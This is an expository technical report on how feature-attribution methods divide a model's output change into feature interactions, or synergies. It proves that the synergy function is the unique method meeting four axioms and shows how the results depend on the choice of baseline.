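# Feature synergies in models with continuous inputs: when an account of interactions is unique, and how explanation methods divide them

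## Attributions, interactions and the axioms used to judge them

Feature attribution methods are used to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of numbers, called features, and outputs one number, such as a price, a risk or the score for one class of image. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its part in that output. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe a hospital patient whose predicted risk of Alzheimer's disease is higher than a standard patient's. Attribution aims to identify which entries in the patient's record account for the difference.

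The comparison with a standard patient is essential because a score for blood pressure means little except relative to some other blood pressure the patient might have had. The methods treated here therefore compare the actual input with a reference input, called the baseline, and divide the resulting change in output among the features. This is easy for a linear model. If the output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … and the baseline values are x'₁, x'₂, …, feature i contributes βᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), and the contributions add up to the whole change.

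Most trained models are not linear, and the effect of one feature often depends on the value of another. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts daily bike rentals from the weather. If the model is more sensitive to wind at some temperatures than at others, wind and temperature interact, but their two scores don't show this. Interactions are a property of the model, not the data, so two features can interact strongly even if they are uncorrelated, and can rise and fall together in every record without interacting.

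### What single-feature scores leave out

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an interaction with the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The model in the example rates it as positive, and masking "never" turns the rating negative. Methods that score words one at a time credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although neither word is positive by itself and the sentiment comes from the pair. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) argues that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a network without a detectable interaction there needs fixing.

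*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compares how two networks classify the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and the paper's interaction method found a positive interaction in "not bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and the method found mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

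Their smallest case is a network that computes exclusive-or on two on-off features. It outputs 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise. With "both off" as the baseline, Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, gives each feature a score of zero for the input "both off" and also for the input "both on". The zeros are right for "both off", since nothing has changed from the baseline. For "both on", they don't show that each feature alone would have raised the output by 1, or that the interaction between the two cancels this combined increase of 2.

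That −2 is a synergy, meaning the part of an output change that is due to a group of features and that none of its smaller subgroups accounts for. The word has another meaning in information theory. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition, in which synergy is information about a target variable that several sources give together and none gives alone. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter with the key. The exclusive-or of two fair coins has one bit of synergy in this sense, which is an average over all outcomes and uses no baseline. The synergy meant here is defined for one input, is measured in the units of the model's output, and can be negative. There is also no agreed measure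 of information-theoretic synergy, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. The rest of this report does not use the information-theoretic notion.

### The model, the baseline and the mixed points

The notation follows *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). A model has n features, and N = {1, …, n} is the set of them. Each feature takes real values in some interval, so the possible inputs form a box, and the model is a function F from that box to the real numbers. The input to be explained is x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the baseline is x' = (x'₁, …, x'ₙ).

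By definition, the scores here depend only on the function F, so two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this an axiom called implementation invariance and showed that two well-known methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it. The baseline value of a feature represents its absence; for an image network, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. Other baselines give different scores, but the baseline x' is fixed for now.

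For any group S of features, the mixed point x_S has the input values for the features in S and the baseline values for the rest:

(x_S)ᵢ = xᵢ if i is in S, and (x_S)ᵢ = x'ᵢ if it is not.

With S = N this is the input, and with S empty it is the baseline. The 2ⁿ such combinations are the corners of the smaller box between the baseline and the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues use only these corners, which suits text, where a word is either present or missing. A continuous feature also has values in between, and some methods use them.

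One small function serves as the running example:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ + x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃²

The baseline is (0, 0, 0), the input is (2, 3, 1), and each feature ranges from 0 to 3. The eight mixed points give these outputs:

| Features at their input value | Mixed point | Output F |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 3, 0) | 18 |
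| 1 and 3 | (2, 0, 1) | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 3, 1) | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 3, 1) | 30 |

The output changes by 30, to which the three terms of F contribute 6, 12 and 12. A single score per feature is awkward because a feature's effect can depend on which others are present. Switching on feature 2, for example, adds nothing when features 1 and 3 are absent, 12 when only feature 1 is present, and 24 when both are.

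### Scores for features and scores for groups

An attribution method is a rule A that takes the input x, the baseline x' and the model F and returns n numbers, one per feature. Aᵢ(x, x', F) is the share of feature i. A k-th order interaction method is a rule Iᵏ that takes the same arguments and returns a number for every group of at most k features. Iᵏ_S(x, x', F) is the score of the group S. An attribution method is the case k = 1.

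The number of groups to score is C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k), where C(n, j) counts the ways to pick j features out of n. For the running example that makes 3 scores at first order, 6 at second and 7 at third. With 100 features the figures are 100, 5,050 and 166,750. (Some definitions add a score for the empty group, to hold the output at the baseline. In the example it is zero, and it plays no part in dividing the change.)

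Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that "the interaction among these features" could mean what the group adds beyond all its subgroups, the total effect of the group with its subgroups included, or some weighted average. For features 1 and 2 in the example, the first meaning gives 12 and the second gives 18, because it also includes the 6 that feature 1 produces alone. They adopt the first meaning, as does the rest of this report, since otherwise the scores would count the same 6 twice.

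### Four axioms

Attribution methods can't be checked against true scores, because nobody has them. For an image network, Sundararajan and colleagues considered altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls. But the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could separate such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have.

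Attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently, so some standard is needed to judge them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

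Many of the axioms come from cooperative game theory, where players earn a sum together and must divide it. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use a toy game to show how a reasonable-looking rule goes wrong. Alone, three players earn 1, 2 and 4; all together they earn 8. If each player's score is the average earnings of the teams that include that player, the scores are 4.25, 5 and 6. They add up to 15.25, nearly twice the 8 there is to divide. Player 1's score would also rise by 1.5 if player 2 became more productive and raised the earnings of every team with player 2 in it by 3, even though player 1 would still add exactly 1 to every team.

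*Completeness* deals with the first fault. The scores must add up to the change in output:

Σ Iᵏ_S(x, x', F) = F(x) − F(x'), where the sum runs over all non-empty groups of at most k features.

In the example, the scores must total 30. Completeness rules out scores on an arbitrary scale and scores that miss the change altogether, such as the slope of the model at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 its slope is zero, so a method based on the slope gives the only feature a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory, violates completeness as soon as it scores pairs. Gevaert and Saeys explain that this matters little to game theorists because the index's scores for single players already add up to the full sum, and the scores for pairs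 are extra information rather than further shares of that sum. It is a problem for someone who wants to account for a prediction.

Under *linearity*, if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

Iᵏ(x, x', aF + bG) = a·Iᵏ(x, x', F) + b·Iᵏ(x, x', G).

This rules out, for example, rescaling every explanation so that its largest score is 1, or reporting absolute values. It is also the most useful of the four in practice, because it lets us score the example's terms 3x₁, x₁²x₂ and 2x₁x₂x₃² separately and add the results.

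The *null feature* axiom requires that if F does not vary in xᵢ, then Iᵏ_S(x, x', F) = 0 for every group S that contains i. So the term x₁²x₂ gives nothing to feature 3 or to any group containing it. Without this axiom, a method could split every output change equally among all features, relevant or not, and still meet the other three axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property sensitivity(b), and many papers call it "dummy". Gevaert and Saeys reserve "dummy" for the stronger requirement that a feature which always contributes the same amount gets exactly that amount. Given completeness and linearity, the stronger version follows from the weaker one.

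*Symmetry* means that the numbering of the features has no influence. For any renumbering π,

Iᵏ_πS(πx, πx', F∘π⁻¹) = Iᵏ_S(x, x', F),

which is to say that if one shuffles the columns of the data and adjusts the model to match, the scores move with the columns and do not otherwise change. (For this to make sense every feature must have the same range, as in the example.) The axiom rules out a tempting shortcut: go through the features in column order, switch each from baseline to input, and credit it with the change. In the order 1, 2, 3 this gives scores of 6, 12 and 12. In the order 3, 2, 1 feature 1 gets all 30. Either version satisfies completeness, linearity and null feature.

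Gevaert and Saeys call this property anonymity and use "symmetry" for the weaker property that interchangeable players get equal scores. Symmetry does not force features 1 and 2 to have equal shares of x₁²x₂, because only x₁ is squared. Nor does it force equal shares of 2x₁x₂x₃², where the two features play the same part but have different input values, 2 and 3.

### Who gets the two twelves?

The axioms determine the scores for one of the three terms, 3x₁. Linearity allows each term to be scored separately. Because 3x₁ varies only with feature 1, all other scores for this term are zero by the null feature axiom, and feature 1 receives the full 6 by completeness.

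Now take an attribution method and the term x₁²x₂. Feature 3 gets nothing, so if feature 1 gets p, feature 2 gets 12 − p. For the last term, let features 1 and 2 get q and r, which leaves 12 − q − r for feature 3. The three scores are

A₁ = 6 + p + q, A₂ = 12 − p + r, A₃ = 12 − q − r.

The shares add up to 30 for any p, q and r. The axioms do not determine these three numbers, or even require every share to be positive.

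Even a good choice of p, q and r would not make the interaction visible. Suppose a method returns the scores a₁, a₂ and a₃. The linear model (a₁/2)x₁ + (a₂/3)x₂ + a₃x₃ has no interactions, yet it gets the same three scores at the same input under every method that meets the axioms. Any list of single-feature scores is compatible with a model in which every feature acts alone, provided that no feature with a non-zero score is at its baseline value.

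A second-order method can naturally assign the first 12 to the pair {1, 2}, though the four axioms alone would still allow some of it to go to features 1 and 2 separately. The second 12 depends on all three features. A second-order method has no score for a group of three, so it must divide that 12 among pairs and single features by some rule. A third-order method has a group for every term, but with 100 features it already needs the 166,750 scores counted above.

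Methods that satisfy all four axioms can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two of them on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output increase of 1 to feature 1, whose value sets the minimum. The Shapley value, which averages each feature's contribution over all orders of switching features on, attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, but still called a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

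Both methods divide a joint effect whose size is undisputed. In the running example, we can read the sizes 6, 12 and 12 off the formula. A trained network has no such formula, and it is not obvious that its output change splits into joint effects in only one way.

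## The synergy function and the proof that it is unique

Finding the joint effects does not take a formula: the network's outputs at the mixed points are enough to compute every synergy.

### Synergies by inclusion and exclusion

Let F_S(x) = F(x_S) be the output at the mixed point for the group S. For short, F₁₂ is the output with only features 1 and 2 switched on. Let φ_S be the synergy of the group S. For a single feature it is the change that the feature makes alone:

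φ₁ = F₁ − F(x').

Switching on features 1 and 2 together changes the output by F₁₂ − F(x'). Part of this change is due to each feature alone, and the synergy of the pair is what is left:

φ₁₂ = F₁₂ − F(x') − φ₁ − φ₂ = F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂ + F(x').

For three features, one subtracts the three single effects and the three pair synergies from the total change. After substituting the formulas above and collecting terms, this gives

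φ₁₂₃ = F₁₂₃ − F₁₂ − F₁₃ − F₂₃ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − F(x').

The signs alternate because each subtraction overshoots. The effect of feature 1 alone is contained in both F₁₂ and F₁₃, so subtracting both outputs removes it twice, and adding F₁ puts it back once. This is the inclusion–exclusion principle, familiar from counting the members of overlapping sets. The same pattern holds for a group of any size:

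φ_S(F)(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F(x_T), where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty one.

The table applies the formula to the running example, F = 3x₁ + x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃². The middle column uses only the eight outputs at the mixed points. The last column repeats the calculation, keeping x as a variable.

| Group | Calculation at the input (2, 3, 1) | Synergy as a function of x |
|---|---|---|
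| {1} | 6 − 0 = 6 | 3x₁ |
| {2} | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 18 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 12 | x₁²x₂ |
| {1, 3} | 6 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 30 − 18 − 6 − 0 + 6 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 12 | 2x₁x₂x₃² |

The synergies are 6, 12 and 12, the same as the three terms of F, because each term is zero whenever one of its features is zero. In general, a function's synergies need not match its terms. The function e^(x₁+x₂) has only one term, but with baseline (0, 0) it has a synergy for each feature, e^(x₁) − 1 and e^(x₂) − 1, and one for the pair, (e^(x₁) − 1)(e^(x₂) − 1).

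A group's synergy measures what the group adds beyond the synergies of its smaller subgroups, not its total output. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss the majority function, which outputs 1 if at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. With three features, no feature does anything alone, so each pair has a synergy of 1. The pair synergies add up to 3, but all three features together still produce only 1, so the triple has a synergy of −2. The same −2 appears as a score in the older Shapley interaction index, where Dhamdhere and colleagues call it "a non-intuitive number". As a synergy, it has a simple interpretation as the correction needed because any two features are already enough to produce 1.

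Synergies also describe what a group does when every other feature is absent. In the running example, features 2 and 3 have no synergy, because they have no effect without feature 1. They do interact when feature 1 is present, and the same alternating sum, with feature 1 included in every term, is 30 − 18 − 6 + 6 = 12. Gevaert and Saeys use an identity that connects the two results: the interaction of a group S in the presence of other features T is the sum of the synergies of the groups formed by combining S with each subset of T. Here that sum is φ₂₃ + φ₁₂₃ = 0 + 12. The synergies therefore determine how any group interacts in the presence of any other features.

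### The axioms for a full account

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this formula is the only one that meets four axioms when k = n, meaning that every group of features has its own score. Their theorem covers every real-valued function on the box of possible inputs, and every input and baseline in that box. Two of the axioms are completeness and null feature, as before.

Another is *linearity for zero-valued functions*. If a group S scores zero for a function G, then adding G to the model must leave the score of S as it was:

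if Iⁿ_S(x, x', G) = 0, then Iⁿ_S(x, x', F + G) = Iⁿ_S(x, x', F).

For example, adding 5x₃ to the running example must not change the score of {1, 2}, because the null feature axiom gives {1, 2} a score of zero for 5x₃. Ordinary linearity implies this property but requires much more, including that doubling the model's output doubles the scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn chose the weaker version to assume as little as possible.

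The last axiom is the *baseline test for interactions*, in its version for k = n. Hold every feature outside S at its baseline value and let the features in S take any values at all. If the output never changes, S must score zero:

if F(x_S) is the same for all x, then Iⁿ_S(x, x', F) = 0.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it by what the baseline means. In cost-sharing, the branch of economics where many of these methods originated, the baseline is the state in which nobody demands anything, and someone who demands nothing neither incurs a cost nor affects the costs of others. Similarly, if the features in S have no effect when all others are absent, they do not interact among themselves.

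This axiom is the most open to dispute. In the running example, it requires the pair {2, 3} to score zero, although the two features interact strongly whenever feature 1 is present. The defence is that this interaction needs all three features, so it is counted in the triple's score. Someone who wants the average interaction of features 2 and 3 across all contexts will reject the axiom, but they are not trying to divide the output change into separate parts.

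The uniqueness proof needs neither symmetry nor full linearity, though the synergy function satisfies both. By convention, the synergy function assigns F(x') to the empty group.

### The proof

Let I be any method that meets the four axioms. The aim is to show that the axioms leave it no freedom, and the argument starts by simplifying the function. For a group S, split the model into two parts:

F = F_S + (F − F_S).

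The first part ignores every feature outside S. The second is zero whenever the features outside S are at baseline, because F and F_S then agree. By the baseline test, S scores zero for the second part. By linearity for zero-valued functions, that part can then be dropped, so

I_S(F) = I_S(F_S).

For the pair {1, 2} in the running example, F_S is 3x₁ + x₁²x₂, and the term 2x₁x₂x₃² drops out. A group's score therefore depends only on the model's output when all other features are absent.

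Now take a group with a single feature i. The function F_{i} varies with no other feature, so every other non-empty group contains a null feature and scores zero. Completeness then gives the whole change to {i}:

I_{i}(F) = F(x_{i}) − F(x').

In the example, feature 1 gets 6 and the other two get nothing.

The larger groups follow by induction on their size. Suppose the axioms already fix the scores of all groups of up to m features, for every function, and let T be a group of m + 1 features. By the first step, the score of T for F equals its score for F_T. Any group that is not contained in T includes a feature that F_T ignores, so it scores zero. Completeness says that the remaining scores, those of T and its smaller subgroups, add up to F(x_T) − F(x'). The scores of the subgroups are already fixed, and so

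I_T(F) = F(x_T) − F(x') − Σ I_S(F_T), where the sum runs over the non-empty groups S inside T other than T itself.

Every term on the right is known, so I_T(F) has only one possible value. For {1, 2} it is 18 − 0 − 6 − 0 = 12, and for all three features it is 30 − 0 − 6 − 12 = 12. This is the same subtraction that produced the synergies.

So at most one method meets the axioms. To show that one exists, we still need to check that the synergy function meets them.

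- **Completeness.** Add up the synergies of all groups, including the empty one. The output F(x_T) appears once for every group S that contains T, with a plus sign if S has an even number of extra features and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Unless T already contains all features, there are equally many of each, and they cancel. Only F(x) survives, and subtracting the empty group's F(x') leaves the change in output.
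- **Null feature.** Suppose S contains a feature i that F ignores. Pair each subset of S that lacks i with the same subset plus i. The two outputs are equal and have opposite signs, so the sum is zero.
- **Baseline test.** If F(x_S) is the same for all x, every output in the formula for φ_S is the same number. Half of them have a plus sign and half a minus sign.
- **Linearity.** The formula adds outputs with fixed signs, so the synergies of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their synergies.

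The proof requires only that the method can score F_S and F − F_S as well as F. It uses no derivatives or limits.

### What each axiom rules out

None of the uniqueness theorem's four axioms follows from the other three, because for each axiom there is a method that breaks it and satisfies the rest. The table gives these methods' scores for the running example.

| Method | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | Total | Axiom broken |
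|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy function | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | none |
| Every score doubled | 12 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 60 | completeness |
| Half of each single effect moved to a pair | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | null feature |
| The same move, but only if F varies in both features | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | linearity for zero-valued functions |
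| Recursive Shapley of order 3 | 7.94 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 11.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 30 | baseline test |

Doubling breaks only completeness, because a score of zero stays zero and sums of models still behave.

The next method moves half of each feature's own synergy to the pair that the feature forms with the next one in the numbering (the last feature pairs with the first). The total is unchanged, and the method is fully linear. It also passes the baseline test, because if a pair does nothing while the other features are absent, neither of its members does anything alone, so there is no effect to move. But for the model 3x₁, whose output at the input is 6, the method assigns 3 to the pair {1, 2}, although the model does not use feature 2.

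If the method makes the move only when the model varies in both features of the pair, the null feature axiom holds and the scores for the running example stay the same. But adding a term that involves only feature 2 can now change feature 1's score. Feature 1 scores 6 for the model 3x₁ and 0 for the model x₂, but 3 for their sum, 3x₁ + x₂. The sum varies in both features, so the method makes the move, even though the two features still act separately.

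Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to its own output, satisfies every axiom except the baseline test. It splits the 12 from x₁²x₂ into 9 for the pair and 1.5 for each feature. But when feature 2 is at its baseline, the term is zero whatever the value of feature 1, so feature 1 alone should get nothing from it. Recursive Shapley is the only one of the four alternatives that researchers have proposed for use. Its scores are not absurd, but they do not separate a feature's effect alone from its effect in combination with others.

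### Every function is a sum of pure interactions

A corollary in the same paper extends the discussion from scores, the subject of the theorem, to the functions themselves, and shows whether a model splits into joint effects in only one way.

A *pure interaction* of a group S is a function that varies in exactly the features of S and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. With baseline zero, x₁²x₂ is a pure interaction of {1, 2}, but x₁x₂ + x₁ is not, because it still varies with x₁ when x₂ = 0. Every function F on the box can be written in exactly one way as the constant F(x'), which belongs to the empty group, plus a sum of pure interactions of different groups. The terms are the synergies φ_S(F), regarded as functions of x.

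Such a sum exists because the synergies add up to F, by completeness, and each non-zero synergy is a pure interaction. If a feature i in S is at its baseline, switching it on makes no difference, so the outputs with and without i cancel in pairs and the synergy of S is zero. The synergy does not vary with features outside S, because they do not appear in its formula. If F did not depend on some feature in S, the null feature axiom would make the synergy zero everywhere.

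The proof that no other sum exists starts by applying the synergy formula for S to a pure interaction Φ of some group T.

- If T = S, every output in the formula except the one with all features of S switched on is zero, so the result is Φ itself.
- If S contains a feature outside T, the result is zero by the null feature axiom.
- If S is a smaller group inside T, some feature of T is at its baseline in every term, so all the terms are zero.

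The formula for S therefore keeps the pure interaction of S and removes all others. Suppose we write F as any sum of pure interactions. Applying the formula for S to both sides gives φ_S(F) on the left and the sum's term for S on the right, so the two are equal.

None of this requires F to be smooth or even continuous. A function that outputs 1 when two features both exceed some threshold above their baselines, and 0 otherwise, is a pure interaction with a jump in it. So the result covers decision trees and random forests as well as neural networks. Another useful case is the larger of two non-negative features. With baseline (0, 0),

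max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − min(x₁, x₂),

and the three terms on the right are its synergies. At the input (1, 1) they are 1, 1 and −1: either feature alone would have raised the output to 1, and the negative synergy removes the duplicate. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention this same input as one where Integrated Gradients has no answer, because the derivatives it needs do not exist on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The synergies need no derivatives.

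The synergies are unique, but there can be many of them. A model with n features has 2ⁿ − 1, not counting the empty group, and the theorem allows most of them to be non-zero.

### From coalition games to continuous inputs

The alternating sum is much older than machine learning. In its general form it is the *Möbius transform*. Given a function v that assigns a number to every subset of a finite set, the transform assigns to each subset S the number

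a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

and adding up a(T) over all subsets T of S recovers v(S). Neither list contains more information than the other. Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, trace the idea to number theory. Euler and Gauss used the pattern implicitly, and Möbius used it in 1832 to invert functions whose values are sums over divisors. In 1964 Gian-Carlo Rota extended it from divisibility to a very broad class of ordered structures, which includes the subsets of a set ordered by inclusion. Forré and Jansma themselves extend it to outputs that are vectors and to hierarchies drawn as directed graphs, where the synergy of a node is again what its ancestors leave unexplained.

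Game theorists derived the same numbers in a different way. As Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that every cooperative game is a weighted sum of *unanimity games*. In a unanimity game, a team earns 1 if it includes every member of some fixed group, and 0 otherwise. The weights are unique. In papers from 1959 and 1963, John Harsanyi interpreted each weight as a *dividend* that the corresponding group produces and can share among its members.

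In the three-player game of Gevaert and Saeys, for example, the players earn 1, 2 and 4 alone and 8 together. In pairs, players 1 and 2 earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 5, and players 2 and 3 earn 7. The first two pairs earn what their members would earn separately, so their dividends are zero. Players 2 and 3 earn 1 more than they would separately, so their dividend is 1. The dividend of all three is 8 − 3 − 5 − 7 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 0. Any group therefore earns the sum of what its members earn alone, plus 1 if it includes both players 2 and 3.

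Two recent interaction indices reduce to the same formula when k = n. For groups smaller than k, the Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues equals the alternating sum. For groups of exactly k features, it averages that sum over different sets of other features being present. When k = n, the only group of size k contains every feature, which leaves no others to average over, so the index is the Möbius transform for every group. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead chooses the scores that best reproduce the model's output at all the mixed points. The fit is usually only approximate when there are fewer scores than points, but at k = n there are as many scores as points, so the fit is exact and the scores are again the Möbius transform.

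*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) cites Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) for the broader result that Shapley interaction indices computed for all group sizes recover the Möbius transform. This result cannot hold for the original Shapley interaction index, which gives every pair in the three-feature majority function a score of 0, whereas the Möbius transform gives each pair 1.

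The version for continuous inputs gives the same numbers as the Harsanyi dividends. Once the input and the baseline are fixed, F(x_S) is a number for each group S, and the synergies are the dividends of the resulting game. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) computes dividends in this way for the change between a data point and a counterfactual version of it. The unique decomposition also has precedents. Mathematicians know the same formula as the anchored decomposition, and *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (Tyagi and Vybiral, 2019) proves that a continuous function has only one decomposition into continuous parts that vanish when any of their variables is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not assume continuity, but the larger difference is that their theorem is about explanation methods.

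The earlier results for set functions assume that a method uses only the 2ⁿ outputs at the mixed points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow it to use anything about F, including its derivatives and its values between baseline and input, so their axioms are weaker. Take the function x₁(2 − x₁), with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2. The output is 0 at both points, so feature 1 is null in the set function. In the continuous setting the null feature axiom does not apply, because the output rises to 1 in between, and a method could give feature 1 some credit. The theorem shows that no method can do so and still satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore prove that full-order scores depend only on the mixed points, which the earlier results assumed. A gradient-based method that scores every group must either return the synergies or break one of the four axioms.

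The other benefit is that each synergy is a function, not just a number. In the running example, the pair {1, 2} and the triple both have a synergy of 12 at the input (2, 3, 1). If feature 1 falls from 2 to 1, the pair's synergy drops to 3 and the triple's to 6, because x₁ is squared in the pair's synergy but not in the triple's. The eight outputs at the original input don't show this difference, but a method that uses derivatives can take it into account when it divides a synergy among features.

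## How the answer depends on what "absent" means

The uniqueness theorem holds for one fixed baseline. With another baseline the synergies are just as unique, but they are different numbers.

The product x₁x₂ is enough to show this. Around a baseline (c, d) it can be rewritten as

x₁x₂ = cd + d(x₁ − c) + c(x₂ − d) + (x₁ − c)(x₂ − d).

The first term is the output at the baseline, the next two are the synergies of the single features, and the last is the synergy of the pair. At the input (2, 3), where the output is 6, four baselines give these values:

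| Baseline | Output at baseline | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −1 | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

From the baseline (0, 0), the whole change is synergy. From (1, 1), more than half of the change comes from the features acting alone, and from (3, 1) the synergy is negative. The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) have the same output, so the change to explain is 6 for both, but from (2, 0) all of it comes from feature 2.

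For a smooth function of two features, the pair's synergy is the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ over the rectangle between baseline and input, so moving the baseline can change the synergy by changing the rectangle. For example, the mixed derivative of x₁x₂ is 1 everywhere, so its synergy is the area of the rectangle, with a minus sign if one feature rises from its baseline and the other falls.

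The same problem arises in regression. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses models such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which is the same function as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. The first form has two main effects (effects of single features) and an interaction, while the second has only an interaction. Because both forms make identical predictions, we can't use data to choose between them.

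### Removing one feature at a time

Setting a feature to its baseline value is one way to remove it from a function. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, found a formula that covers many others. For each feature j, let Pⱼ be a linear operation that turns the function F into a new function PⱼF. It must meet three conditions:

- PⱼF does not depend on xⱼ.
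- If F already does not depend on xⱼ, then PⱼF = F.
- The order of removal makes no difference, so PᵢPⱼF = PⱼPᵢF.

Mathematicians call such operations commuting projections. Each one splits F into PⱼF, which is what remains without feature j, and F − PⱼF, which is what the removal takes away. Splitting again for every other feature produces 2ⁿ parts, one for each group S. The part for S is

f_S = ∏_{j in S} (I − Pⱼ) · ∏_{j not in S} Pⱼ F,

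where I is the operation that leaves a function unchanged. In words, remove every feature outside S, then keep only what would disappear if any feature in S were removed too. For the pair {1, 2} in a model with three features, multiplying out gives

f₁₂ = P₃F − P₁P₃F − P₂P₃F + P₁P₂P₃F.

This is the alternating sum of the last section, with a general removal in place of the baseline value.

If Pⱼ sets xⱼ to its baseline value, f_S is the synergy function, and the terms form the anchored decomposition, with the baseline as its anchor. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, trace this decomposition at least to a 1969 work by Ilya Sobol' and note that chemists use it under the name cut-HDMR.

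If Pⱼ instead averages F over the possible values of xⱼ, the result is the *functional ANOVA* decomposition, named after the analysis of variance and usually credited to Wassily Hoeffding (1948). It requires a probability distribution for each feature instead of a single reference value. The table compares the two approaches on the running example, F = 3x₁ + x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃², at the input (2, 3, 1). In the last column, the features are independent and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3.

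| Group | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1, 1) | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 | 22.5 |
| {1} | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| {2} | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| {1, 2} | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 0 | −3 |
| Sum | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Feature 3 scores −9 under averaging because its value of 1 is low for its range, over which x₃² averages 3. With the baseline (1, 1, 1), every group that contains feature 3 scores zero because the feature's input value equals its baseline value.

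An *annihilation condition* makes each decomposition unique. Removing any feature of S from the term f_S must leave zero, so Pⱼf_S = 0 for every j in S. For the anchored decomposition, this means that f_S is zero whenever one of its features is at baseline, which is the defining property of a pure interaction. *Constructive approximation of high-dimensional functions with small efficient dimension* (Rieger and Wendland, 2024) states the uniqueness result in this form. For functional ANOVA, f_S must average to zero over each of its features while the others stay fixed.

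The uniqueness proof for pure interactions also works in both cases, because applying the formula for S to any sum of terms that satisfy the condition makes every term zero except the one for S.

Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) show in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* that each term of the uniform functional ANOVA is the average of the corresponding anchored terms over all possible anchors. For x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), the pair's synergy from the anchor (c, d) is (2 − c)(3 − d). Its average over all anchors with c and d between 0 and 3 is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is the functional ANOVA term.

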